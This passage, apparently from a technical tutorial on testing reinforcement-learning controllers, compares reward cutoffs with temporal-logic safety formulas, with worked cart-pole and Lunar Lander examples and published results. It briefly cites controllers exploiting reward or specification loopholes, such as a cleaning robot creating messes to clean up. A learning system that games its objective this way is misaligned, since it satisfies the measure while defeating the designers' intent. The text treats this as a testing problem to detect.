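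"Average reward" can also mean the reward per step within one run. In cart-pole this is 1 for every run, however early the pole falls. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of cart-pole in which each step earns between 0 and 1, depending on how close the system is to its goal. It divides each run's return by the run's length and averages the result over 25 runs. This formula does not penalise a run for the steps it misses by ending early. For example, a run with 50 steps at 0.95 and 10 at 0.3 before a fall scores 50.5/60 = 0.84. Dividing by the full 250 steps would give 0.20.

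### Where cutoffs come from

The best-known cutoffs are the "solved" scores of OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium succeeded. They have spread widely. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the newer library, reports over 18 million downloads by May 2025. The OpenAI Gym wiki's *Leaderboard* defines solving CartPole-v0, the first version of cart-pole, as an average return of 195 over 100 consecutive runs. For Lunar Lander, where the controller must land a small spacecraft, the score is 200, also over 100 runs. Hsiao, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Unentangled quantum reinforcement learning agents in the OpenAI Gym*, give 475 for CartPole-v1 under the same rule. CartPole-v0 stops after 200 steps and CartPole-v1 after 500, so the cutoffs allow the average return to fall 2.5 percent below the maximum in CartPole-v0 and 5 percent below it in CartPole-v1.

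The current Gymnasium documentation gives the same three numbers but states the rule differently. *Make and register*, by the Farama Foundation, the organisation behind Gymnasium, describes the threshold only as the reward at which an agent counts as having learnt the environment, and gives no number of runs. Its *Lunar Lander* page applies the threshold of 200 to a single episode. An older version of Gymnasium's cart-pole page gives the thresholds as 200 and 500, which are the maximum returns. A tester who reports that a controller "solved" a task should therefore state the cutoff, the number of runs and the version of the task.

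Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, intended these scores for measuring how fast an algorithm learns, not as safety limits. One simple way to measure this is to count the episodes until average performance passes a threshold. They call the choice of threshold "ad-hoc" and give the example of 90 percent of what a very heavily trained agent can achieve. The threshold doesn't reflect how bad a fall would be. The 100 runs may also come from training, while the controller is still changing, so a tester should freeze the controller and collect new runs.

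The cutoff also depends on which reward function is active. Gymnasium's cart-pole has an option, named after Sutton and Barto, that gives 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step that ends in a failure, and changes the threshold to 0. Since a run can return only 0 or −1, the average reaches 0 only if no run fails, so the condition no longer tolerates failures. The OpenAI Gym wiki describes an entry for a car-racing task that counts as solved at a score of 900. The entry's creators had added points back after each crash to help training, and left them in for the evaluation. The entry scored 901 with the extra points and 820 without them.

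The wiki lists no solved score for several tasks, including Pendulum and a two-legged walking robot. For tasks like these, the tester can measure the controller's performance under normal conditions and set the cutoff at a fraction of it, say 90 percent. Glossop and colleagues make a similar comparison without fixing a cutoff. They train controllers without disturbances, then increase the disturbance until all of them fail. A controller trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, kept an almost ideal return with a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons on the cart. Under another disturbance, two controllers scored lower because they failed more often, but the researchers had to replay the runs to see this.

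Setting the required reward as a fraction of a reference score makes sense only if zero is a meaningful baseline. The solved score for mountain-car is −110, and 90 percent of that is −99, which is stricter than normal performance. Allowing a drop of 11 points, to −121, avoids this problem.

The third source is the penalty for a crash. In Lunar Lander, the reward for the last step is −100 if the craft crashes or leaves the screen, and +100 if it comes to rest. A run that collects S points before crashing has a return of S − 100, so it reaches 200 only if S is at least 300. In general, every run that crashes falls below the cutoff only if the penalty is larger than the difference between the most points a run can collect before crashing and the cutoff.

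The motorway example has no crash penalty. At 20 steps per second, a car that speeds for 9 seconds and then crashes still has about 180 points, above the cutoff of 100. For the cutoff to catch a crash at the last moment, when the car may have 200 points, the penalty would have to exceed 100. Zolfagharian and colleagues warn that even with a penalty, a run with a functional fault can earn an acceptable reward.

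Averaging weakens the penalty further. If good landings return 250 and crashes return −100, a controller that crashes 14 times in 100 runs still averages 201. Even if a crash returned −1,000, the controller could crash four times and still average 200. A cutoff that relies on a crash penalty should therefore apply to each run separately.

### Why testers use reward

A reward condition needs no new modelling, because the reward function already exists and the simulator computes it at every step. The same few lines of test code work for any task. To write a temporal-logic formula, the tester must choose signals, time windows and units. With a reward condition, the tester inherits such choices from whoever designed the training, who may have made them to speed up learning.

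Return also measures performance. A car that never moves satisfies a formula that only forbids collisions, but it would fail a cutoff on return. The two work well together, as in R > c ∧ □ ¬collision, which requires the car to earn a return above c without ever colliding.

Different laboratories can also test different controllers on the same task and compare the scores directly, provided the task is identical. Brockman and colleagues promise a new version number whenever an environment changes, which should keep scores on CartPole-v0 distinct from scores on v1. However, the Sutton and Barto option changes the reward within v1, so a tester has to report it separately. Raw returns are not comparable between tasks, since 200 is the maximum in CartPole-v0 and the solved score in Lunar Lander.

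The broadest current example is *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which is built from over sixty tasks, including tasks for walking robots, robot arms and teams of controllers. Its disruptions can change what the controller observes, the action it sends, or the environment, for example gravity, wind or the length of a robot's leg. They can be random or adversarial, and occur at every step or only occasionally. Gu and colleagues usually measure robustness by performance in the environment where the controller is deployed.

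Their experiments distinguish controllers trained with the disruption from those exposed to it only in testing. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, they added random noise to the observations or actions of controllers trained with PPO. Return fell quickly as the noise grew, especially for controllers trained without noise. In another experiment, a large language model received the state and reward of a simulated four-legged robot and chose how to falsify the robot's observations. This reduced the return more than uniform random noise did, and attacks every 100 steps reduced it more than attacks every 500.

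The results are curves of return with no passing threshold, so a tester who wants a pass-or-fail result has to set one. For tasks with safety constraints, such as a speed limit or a ban on falling, Gu and colleagues report a safety cost separately from the return. That is sensible, because in a single total the reward for speed could offset the penalty for falling.

Gu and colleagues also name other ways to turn many returns into one number, including the worst case and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen share of the worst runs. For the cart-pole controller with the worn battery, the ordinary average is 476, the CVaR for the worst tenth is 260, and the worst run returns 180. Only the ordinary average is above a cutoff of 475.

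## Checking whether reward can stand in for safety

Imagine a wall 1 m to each side of the centre of the cart-pole track. The reward function still gives 1 point for every step, so it takes no account of the wall. The safety requirement is □( |position| < 1 ). Two runs last the full 500 steps:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 500 | 500 |
| Verdict with a cutoff of 475 | Pass | Pass |
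| Furthest distance from the centre | 0.6 m | 2.0 m |
| Robustness value of the formula | 0.4 | −1 |
| Verdict of the formula | Pass | Fail |

On a real track, the cart in run B would have hit the wall. No other cutoff would separate the two runs, because their returns are equal.

A safe run can also miss the cutoff. In mountain car, every step subtracts 1 point, and the task counts as solved at −110. Zolfagharian and colleagues use a version in which crossing the left edge of the track is the safety violation. A car that stays well clear of that edge and reaches the flag in 150 steps is safe, but its score of −150 misses the cutoff.

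Testers use return to decide whether a run passed and to choose which conditions a search tries next. A reward function can be good for one purpose and useless for the other, so it's worth checking the two uses separately.

### Where return and safety part ways

Return is a sum, so good steps can make up for a dangerous one. Suppose the reward at each step is the cart's distance from the wall in metres, negative if the cart is past it. One ten-step run stays 0.9 m away for nine steps and then goes 0.2 m past the wall, for a return of 7.9. Another stays 0.5 m away throughout, for a return of 5. The "always" operator takes the lowest value in each run, which is −0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

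Real reward functions have this flaw. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) describes a typical reward function for a simulated robot arm. The function adds the arm's distances from two obstacles and subtracts its distance from the goal, each with a weight. At equal distances from the goal, an arm 2 units from one obstacle and 0 from the other earns as much reward as an arm 1 unit from both.

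A reward function may also omit the hazard, as in the example with the wall. Sometimes it even favours the unsafe action. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that if a car's reward depends on when it arrives, driving through stop signs raises the return.

Finally, return can saturate, as in cart-pole, where every full run returns 500 however far the pole swings.

### Order, deadlines and what a per-step reward can express

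In an MDP, the reward at each step depends on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Many safety rules do depend on what happened earlier. Take the rule from the car example, that whenever the gap is below 10 m, speed must fall below 5 m/s within 3 seconds. The gap stays at 8 m for the whole of two runs, and these are the speeds in m/s, once per second:

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Robustness value |
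|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Run D | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Run C breaks the rule at the start, because the car is still doing 6 m/s after 3 seconds. Run D complies, but both runs contain the same states, four at 6 m/s and three at 4 m/s. Any reward that depends only on gap and speed therefore adds up to the same return for both. Adding a timer to the state fixes this. The timer counts how long the car has been too fast, so the reward function can include a penalty for reaching 3 seconds.

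Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this limit formally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They prove that some tasks have no matching per-step reward function for each of three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. If the two policies that do this are both optimal, then either action is optimal in either state, so choosing the same action in both states is also optimal, which violates the task. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the current position.

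Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function. In a finite environment, their algorithm finds a suitable reward function in polynomial time or shows that none exists.

They also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. This matters particularly for robustness tests because every setting of pole mass or push force is a separate environment, so a reward that ranks controllers correctly under default conditions may rank them wrongly when conditions change. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work, giving exact conditions for three further classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and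 tasks that depend on risk.

In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) examine what happens when a reward derived from a temporal-logic formula is badly chosen. They use linear temporal logic, an older relative of MTL without time bounds, and consider runs that never end. In one example, the controller starts in a corner of a square of four cells and can rest or move. A move takes it to one of the two adjacent cells, here with equal probability. The controller must never enter the cell diagonally opposite the start and must eventually stay for good in one of the two cells next to the start. Moving once and then resting always meets both requirements.

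An earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues derived rewards from the formula but could reward only one of the two acceptable cells at a time. If the first move leads to the other cell, a controller that maximises this reward moves again. Half the time it enters the forbidden cell, and otherwise it returns to the start and tries again. Its chance of success x satisfies x = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2)x, so x = 2/3, even though another strategy always succeeds.

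Differences in how often controllers earn reward can cause a similar error. Suppose a controller earns 1 point whenever it makes progress. One controller always meets the requirement and makes progress every ten steps, so it averages 0.1 points per step. Another makes progress at every step in half of its runs and fails completely in the rest, so it averages 0.5. Choosing by average reward would select the second controller, even though it is less reliable.

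Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, cite Hahn and colleagues as showing that reward engineering cannot capture temporal-logic constraints in general. That is true of rewards on the ordinary state, but Hahn and colleagues also construct a reward that works. They add to the state an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the formula. Whenever the automaton records progress of the required kind, the run jumps with a small probability to a final state, the only one that earns reward. If this probability is small enough, a controller that maximises reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

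Hahn and colleagues tried the method on 21 small models, and a model checker confirmed the probabilities it learned. The jump probability had to be chosen carefully. In one model, setting it too high made a strategy that always fails look as good as one that always succeeds, and the learned mixture of the two satisfied the formula only half the time. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) is part of later work that turns such formulas into average rewards.

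### What happened when testers relied on reward

Zolfagharian and colleagues built a search tool called STARLA to find functional faults (runs that reach an unsafe state). They tested it on a cart-pole controller and a mountain-car controller, both trained with deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the highest. In cart-pole, they count a run as a functional fault if the cart moves more than 2.4 m from the centre, because this could cause damage, but they treat a falling pole as normal behaviour. The controller earns the standard 1 point per step, up to a limit of 200 steps, so a run that ends at step 150 earns 150 points whether the pole fell or the cart left the track.

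The cart-pole controller averaged a return of 124. In random testing, the cart left the track in about 1,789 of 5,441 runs, or 33 percent. The mountain-car controller crossed the left edge in 13 percent of random runs, even though doing so earned the lowest possible reward.

STARLA starts with random runs and evolves them. It splices runs at states to which the controller assigns similar action values, and sometimes alters a state slightly and lets the simulator continue from there. It favours runs with a low return, a high predicted probability of a fault, or low certainty in the controller's choices. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, predicts this probability from only a list of the kinds of state that a run visits, without using the return. Its precision and recall were 97 percent for cart-pole and 99 percent for mountain car. At the end, STARLA executes the most promising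 runs and discards any that the controller would not produce.

With the same number of simulations, STARLA found 2,367 faults in cart-pole against 1,789 for random testing, and 466 against 390 in mountain car. These figures leave out the 1,500 random runs that STARLA started from. With those included, the totals were 2,861 against 2,291 in cart-pole and 657 against 591 in mountain car. The gains come from all three criteria together, so they don't show how much low return contributed.

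Zolfagharian and colleagues also extracted rules that describe the failures. In one typical cart-pole failure, the cart is close to the right edge and the pole leans strongly to the right. To keep the pole up and keep earning reward, the controller has to push right, which causes a fault by taking the cart off the track.

Those controllers failed often. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tested much better ones, which failed in only 226 of 100,000 random tests on cart-pole, 164 on Lunar Lander, 56 on mountain car and 112 on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. Each test set the starting conditions and then let the controller run without interference.

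Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), does not use reward. It spreads tests evenly over the range of starting conditions but gives priority to those a person would expect to be hardest. In cart-pole these are the edges of the range, and in mountain car a standstill at the bottom of the valley. They compared PRT with random testing and with three tools that rely mainly on reward: MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, which modify earlier test cases, and QD, an evolutionary search. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

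| Method | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT (ignores reward) | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

In cart-pole, the tools guided by reward needed three to five times as many tests as random testing. Every passing run returned exactly 500, so reward did not distinguish runs that nearly failed from runs that passed easily. A cutoff of 500 would still have classified these runs correctly, because every failure ended the run early.

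In Lunar Lander, returns did vary, but some safe landings from the middle of the range also had low returns, which drew the search towards safe conditions. In Humanoid, PRT had the best average, but its lead over CureFuzz and QD could be due to chance (p = 0.21 and 0.17).

PRT succeeds partly because it ignores reward and partly because a person judges which conditions are hard. Random testing uses neither reward nor human judgement, so it is the fairer baseline for judging reward. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz received 2,000 passing runs in advance, which the table does not count. Even with this help, they did worse than random testing in cart-pole and Lunar Lander.

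### When low return does lead to failures

Mountain car is the exception because its return was almost the same thing as the margin to failure. Lin and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the car needed more than 200 steps to reach the flag, and each step subtracted 1 point from the return. A run of 190 steps therefore returned −190 and was 10 steps from failing. Conditions with low returns surrounded those that caused failures, and MDPFuzz found a failure after 96 tests on average, compared with 2,177 for random testing.

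A reward function for a more ordinary hazard can have the same property if its penalty grows as the hazard gets closer. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car that loses points for driving near the edge of its lane or near other vehicles. A search for low returns then leads towards accidents. A penalty for collisions alone doesn't guide the search this way, because a car that misses another by 10 cm loses nothing.

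Such a penalty improves the search more than it improves the verdict. Suppose the cart-pole loses 1 point per step for every metre that the cart is beyond 0.5 m from the centre:

| Run | Steps beyond 0.5 m | Average excess | Return | Cutoff of 475 | Wall at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks at 0.6 m | 20 | 0.05 m | 499 | Pass | Safe |
| Peaks at 2.0 m | 100 | 0.8 m | 420 | Fail | Hits the wall |
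| Peaks briefly at 1.1 m | 30 | 0.3 m | 491 | Pass | Hits the wall |
| Stays at 0.8 m | 500 | 0.3 m | 350 | Fail | Safe |

With the penalty, the runs that peak at 0.6 m and 2.0 m now have different returns, which a search can follow. But the cutoff still misclassifies the last two runs, because return depends on how long the cart spent near the wall as well as how close it came. The tester can use this reward to guide the search and the formula to determine which runs fail.

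### Rewards built from the formula

Another approach is to compute the reward from the formula in the first place. Li and colleagues give the controller a single reward at the end of each run, equal to the run's robustness value. For an arm that has to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles, the formula is

◇□( d < 0.2 ) ∧ □( d₁ > r₁ ∧ d₂ > r₂ )

where d is the distance to the goal, d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the obstacles, and r₁ and r₂ are the obstacles' radii. In words, the arm must eventually reach the goal and stay there, and must always avoid the obstacles. The reward is the smaller of the two parts' values, so closeness to the goal cannot offset a collision. It also depends on the whole run, so it can express order.

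Li and colleagues compared this reward with two designed by hand: a set of fixed bonuses and penalties, and a weighted sum of distances. On the task above, a carefully tuned weighted sum did about as well. On a harder task, in which the arm had to visit three goals in order, the formula's reward did much better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed bonuses and penalties. But Li and colleagues measured success by the robustness value, which only one of the three controllers had been trained to maximise.

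The experiment with a real robot is more convincing. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table. It had to keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot, and then open the gripper. After about 800 practice runs of 6 seconds each, the controller trained on the formula succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-designed reward never learned when to open the gripper.

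Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's position by hand to match the other quantities, because otherwise the robot might have worked on only one part of the task. The reward also arrives only at the end of a run, so the controller gets little information about which actions helped.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, instead provide a reward at every step. They translate the formula into a quantitative reward monitor, a small machine that stores values such as the worst margin so far. All values lie between 0 and 1. In cart-pole, "balanced" has the value 1 when the pole is vertical and 0 when it leans 12 degrees or more. If the pole leans 2, 5 and 3 degrees at three successive steps, the values are 0.83, 0.58 and 0.75. For "always balanced", the monitor outputs the lowest value so far, which gives 0.83, 0.58 and 0.58. After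 a safety violation, the reward stays at zero or at a fixed penalty for the rest of the run.

Adalat and Belardinelli tested these monitors in 12 environments, using a separate measure of task completion that the controllers never received. The quantitative monitors beat simpler true-or-false monitors in all but Frozen Lake, a small grid world. They clearly beat the environments' standard rewards in only two, mountain car (42.3 against 39.8 percent) and the puzzle Sokoban (53.2 against 50.2). In cart-pole, they reached 33.3 percent, against 44.7 for the standard reward. Adalat and Belardinelli attribute differences between the two kinds of monitor to how well someone can define the quantities for each environment.

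The return from such a monitor is still a sum of per-step rewards. If the pole first leans too far at step 490 of 500 and the reward is zero from then on, the run loses only about 2 percent of the maximum return. To decide whether a run satisfied the formula, the tester should therefore use the monitor's value for the formula at the end of the run, not the return.

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, train controllers with a smooth replacement for the minimum, whose sign does not always match the verdict. They evaluate the trained controllers with the ordinary minimum, and report separately whether each run stayed safe and what standard reward it earned.

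Even the ordinary robustness value is a proxy, because it measures only the conditions in the formula. Adalat and Belardinelli's cart-pole specification requires the cart to reach position 2 and stay there. When the cart in run B is at 2.0 m, it gets the maximum value for position, although it would have crashed on a track with a wall at 1 m.

Formulas can have loopholes as well. Li and colleagues repeat a well-known example in which a cleaning robot, rewarded for each mess it clears up, learns to make messes first. The formula "whenever there is a mess, it must be gone within 60 seconds" doesn't prevent this, because a robot that spills something and wipes it up in time complies. The formula also has to forbid making the mess. A controller trained on a formula with such a loophole may exploit it and still pass a test that uses the same formula, so the tester should also check for the hazard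 another way.

### Counting the disagreements

Whether reward is good enough for a particular controller is something a tester can measure. The tester freezes the controller, collects runs across the range of conditions, and records the return and the formula's robustness value for each. No extra simulation is necessary, because both come from the same recorded run. Each run then goes into one of four cells. These are invented results for 1,000 cart-pole runs with the wall at 1 m:

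| | Formula passes | Formula fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of 475 or more | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Return below 475 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The verdicts agree in 950 runs, or 95 percent, but most of that agreement comes from easy runs that pass both checks. Of the 110 runs in which the cart went past the wall, 40 had an acceptable return, so a test based on reward would have missed 36 percent of the safety failures. In the 10 runs at the bottom left, the pole fell but the cart stayed clear of the wall. These are performance failures, which the tester may still want to report.

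The tester should replay some of the runs where the verdicts disagree, especially the 40. Replaying them may reveal a hazard that the reward omits, or a mistake in the formula, such as a wrong unit or a limit that is too strict.

A different cutoff may reduce the number of disagreements. To see whether any cutoff could remove them all, the tester compares the highest return among the unsafe runs with the lowest among the safe ones. If the unsafe return is at least as high as the safe one, no cutoff can separate the groups. In this example, a single full-length run past the wall rules out every cutoff, because it returns 500, the maximum for any run.

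Random runs of a good controller contain too few failures to fill the right-hand column. At the failure rate that Lin and colleagues measured for cart-pole, 1,000 random runs would include about two failures. Finding no disagreements in so few failures means very little. The tester can add runs from harder conditions or from a search guided by the formula, but should keep them in a separate table because they no longer show how often failures occur. A search guided by low return is a poor source of extra runs because it concentrates on the bottom row, while the failures that reward misses are in the top row.

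To find out whether return can guide a search, the tester takes only the runs that pass both the reward and temporal-logic specifications, and checks whether runs that satisfy the formula by a smaller margin also have lower return. A rank correlation, which compares the order of the runs on the two measures, is enough. If all these runs have the same return, as in the cart-pole experiment by Lin and colleagues, the tester should use the formula's margin to guide the search instead.

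The results apply only to the controller, reward function and range of conditions that the tester used. With a weaker push, for example, the cart may need more track to recover the pole, so more full-length runs would go past the wall and be counted in the top right cell.

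## Setting thresholds for training and for testing

Every specification contains numbers that someone has to choose. In □( |position| < 1 ), the number is the distance at which the cart counts as unsafe. The same quantity can have one limit in training and another in testing. For example, training may penalise a cart for going more than 1.0 m from the centre (the training threshold), while the test fails it only at 1.2 m (the test threshold). A looser test threshold can be sensible if the real danger lies further out.

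### Why the test limit can be looser

Suppose the track has a solid stop 1.3 m from the centre. If the training and test limits were both 1.0 m, a cart that peaked at 1.01 m would fail, and the tester couldn't tell whether the controller was at fault or the position was a centimetre off. If the test limit were 1.2 m instead, still short of the stop, a cart that failed would have gone at least 20 cm past the training limit.

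The right gap depends on the error in the measured peak. Let c be the training limit, c + m the test limit, h the position of the hazard, and e the largest error in the peak, from sensor noise and from mistakes in the simulator. The test limit should meet two conditions:

- **m ≥ e.** If the measured peak is above c + m, the true peak is above c + m − e, which is at least c. Every failure is then a real breach of the training limit.
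- **c + m + e ≤ h.** If the measured peak is below c + m, the true peak is below c + m + e, so a cart that passes has not reached the hazard.

With c = 1.0, h = 1.3 and e = 0.05, m can range from 0.05 to 0.25, so a test limit of 1.2 metres works. Both conditions can hold only if h − c is at least 2e. If e were 0.2 metres, no test limit would work, and the engineer would have to lower the training limit to 0.9 metres or improve the simulator.

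The error e applies to the peak of a whole run, and a small sensor error can shift that peak by a much larger amount. One way to estimate e is to run the real cart several times, reproduce the conditions in the simulator, and compare the peaks.

An engineer can also derive these limits from the position of the hazard, which here is a stop at 1.3 m. Subtracting 0.1 m for model error gives a test limit of 1.2 m, and subtracting another 0.2 m for controller overshoot gives a training limit of 1.0 m. The gap between the two limits is the same whether it is described as tightening the training limit or loosening the test limit. Whether the gap is safe depends on where the stop is. If the stop were at 1.1 m, a cart could hit it and still pass the test.

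### The effect on the robustness value

For □( |x| < c ), the margin at each moment is c − |x|, and "always" takes the smallest, so the robustness value is c minus the peak of |x|. Replacing c with c + m adds exactly m to the value of every run. Here are five runs:

| Peak (m) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with a limit of 1.0 m | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.3 |
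| Value with a limit of 1.2 m | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

Three runs fail at 1.0 m, but only the one that reaches the stop fails at 1.2 m. Any run that passes the strict limit also passes the looser one, but the reverse is not always true. Changing the limit does not change the order of the runs, so a search for the lowest value still favours the same run.

Loosening one limit in a conjunction by m may raise the conjunction's value by less than m. Let A be the margin to that limit and B the margin to the other. The value goes from min(A, B) to min(A + m, B). The gain is 0 if B is at most A, m if B is at least A + m, and B − A in between. For example, if the cart's margin is −0.05 and the pole's is 0.05, loosening the cart's limit by 0.2 raises the value only to 0.05, because the pole's margin is now the smaller one. Loosening one limit can also change how the runs rank by value, which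 may send a search to different conditions.

Earlier examples divided each margin by its limit to make the units comparable. When the limits vary, the divisor should stay fixed. A cart that peaks at 0.9 metres has a margin of 0.3 metres at a limit of 1.2 metres. Dividing by the new limit gives 0.25, and the gain from loosening then depends on the peak as well as on *m*.

Raising a number in a formula can make the formula stricter. The braking rule requires a car to slow below 5 m/s within 3 seconds whenever the gap is below 10 m. Raising the 10 m to 15 m makes the rule stricter because it applies sooner. The braking run that passed the original rule earlier began with a gap of 14 m, and the car was still moving at 6 m/s after 3 seconds, so the run fails the new rule by 1 m/s.

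### Deadlines and durations

The same braking run shows what happens when the deadline changes instead:

| Deadline | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness value | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A longer deadline cannot lower the value, because "eventually" takes the best margin over more moments, but the gain varies with each added second. Extending the deadline from 1 to 2 seconds adds 2 and turns a failure into a pass, while the third second adds nothing, because the smallest margin now comes from a moment when the gap was 11 m and the rule did not yet apply. The signal's rate of change limits the gain. In this run the speed never changes by more than 2 m/s in a second, so an extra second can add at most 2.

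An "always" requirement becomes looser as its time window gets shorter. This matters for cart-pole, where a full run lasts only 10 seconds. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) notes that many controllers with a perfect reward over the training horizon eventually became unstable in longer simulations. The researchers changed the training reward to get a more stable controller. If the real machine has to run for a minute, a 10-second test is looser than the requirement, whatever its angle limit.

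A tester can also allow brief breaches. The formula

□( |x| < 1.2 ) ∧ □( |x| ≥ 1.0 → ◇[0,0.5] |x| < 1.0 )

lets the cart go past 1.0 m for up to half a second at a time but never as far as 1.2 m. Some engineering standards contain allowances of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for small generators connected to the power grid, which limits both the voltage at any instant and the total time spent above the limit. Limiting total time requires a counting operator like theirs, because the formula above would accept any number of half-second breaches.

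### Reward cutoffs and failure rates

Lowering a reward cutoff by m also adds exactly m to the robustness value, but an amount of reward is harder to interpret than a distance. In the worn-battery example, each of the ten falls reduced the return by 240 points on average. Over 100 runs, a cutoff of 475 on the average return allows ten such falls and a cutoff of 450 allows twenty, so lowering the cutoff by about 5 percent doubles the number of falls allowed.

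Applying the cutoff to each run doesn't solve the problem. Lowering it from 475 to 300 turns two of the ten falls into passes because the pole fell later in those runs. A buffer in metres separates a cart that came close to the stop from one that hit it, but a buffer in points may separate an early fall from a late one. Loosening a reward cutoff is therefore reasonable when testing performance, but it is a poor way to allow for noise in a safety test.

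A threshold can also apply to the number of failures. The strictest rule is that every run must pass. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the team behind the tolerance study, calls this rule rather restrictive because some failing runs may be extremely unlikely. It suggests that the expected robustness value might be more practical. In the five-run example, the average is −0.02 at a limit of 1.0 m and 0.18 at 1.2 m, so by this measure the controller would pass at 1.2 m even though one cart reached the stop. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) notes of its own results that controllers with similar average values can satisfy the formula at very different rates, because the verdict depends on the sign of each value.

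A rule that allows k failures avoids the averaging. Its value is the robustness value of the run ranked k + 1 from the bottom:

| Failures allowed in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1.0 m | −0.3 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| Limit of 1.2 m | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

To pass, the controller must be allowed three failures with a 1.0 m limit but only one with a 1.2 m limit. Widening the limit excuses small breaches no matter how often they occur, while allowing a failure rate excuses breaches of any size as long as they are rare. If a breach means a crash, setting the allowed rate means deciding how many crashes are acceptable. The test also needs enough runs to check that rate, since a controller that fails 1 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 runs in a row.

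### Limits in published tests

Published tests rarely discuss the two limits together, but a reader can compare the conditions in a paper with those in its training environment. Three papers that test cart-pole allow this comparison to different degrees. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) searches for failures in trained controllers and then corrects them. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) learns a model of the cart and chooses actions that maximise the robustness value of a formula. The 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses cart-pole as its main example. The table also includes one other task from Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta and one from the 2024 tolerance study.

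| Study and task | Limits in the environment | Limits in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, cart-pole | 2.4 m, 0.2095 radians (12 degrees) | 2.4 m, 0.2 radians, momentum within ±2.0 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, cart-pole | 2.4 m, 12 degrees | 0.1 m, 12 degrees |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023), cart-pole | 2.4 m, 12 degrees | Symbols only |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024), CarRun | Average total cost below a limit | Position and speed limits at every moment, symbols only |
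| Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, Lunar Lander | "Solved" at a return of 200 | Return above 0, landing position within ±0.4, tilt limit near the ground |

In cart-pole, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use the same position limit as the environment and an angle limit about half a degree stricter. They also add a momentum limit that the environment lacks, and give no reason for its value. With a budget of 200 simulations, they found 174 failures on average, but they do not report which limits these runs broke, so a reader can't tell in how many the pole fell and in how many the cart only moved too fast.

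Two of the conditions also seem to contain typing errors. The paper gives the cart-pole condition as "angle > 0.2", which would require the pole to lean. The lander condition requires a tilt above −1 or below 1, which is true of every angle. Anyone who reuses published limits should first check them on a run that ought to fail.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta justify some of their limits. They set a minimum return of −300 for a pendulum because they want it to become upright without swinging round twice. For a two-legged walker, they use the body angles at which it falls over. They don't explain why their return cutoff for Lunar Lander is 0, which is much looser than the benchmark's 200. But their position limit catches failures that the return misses, such as landings that returned more than 200 but were too far from the flags.

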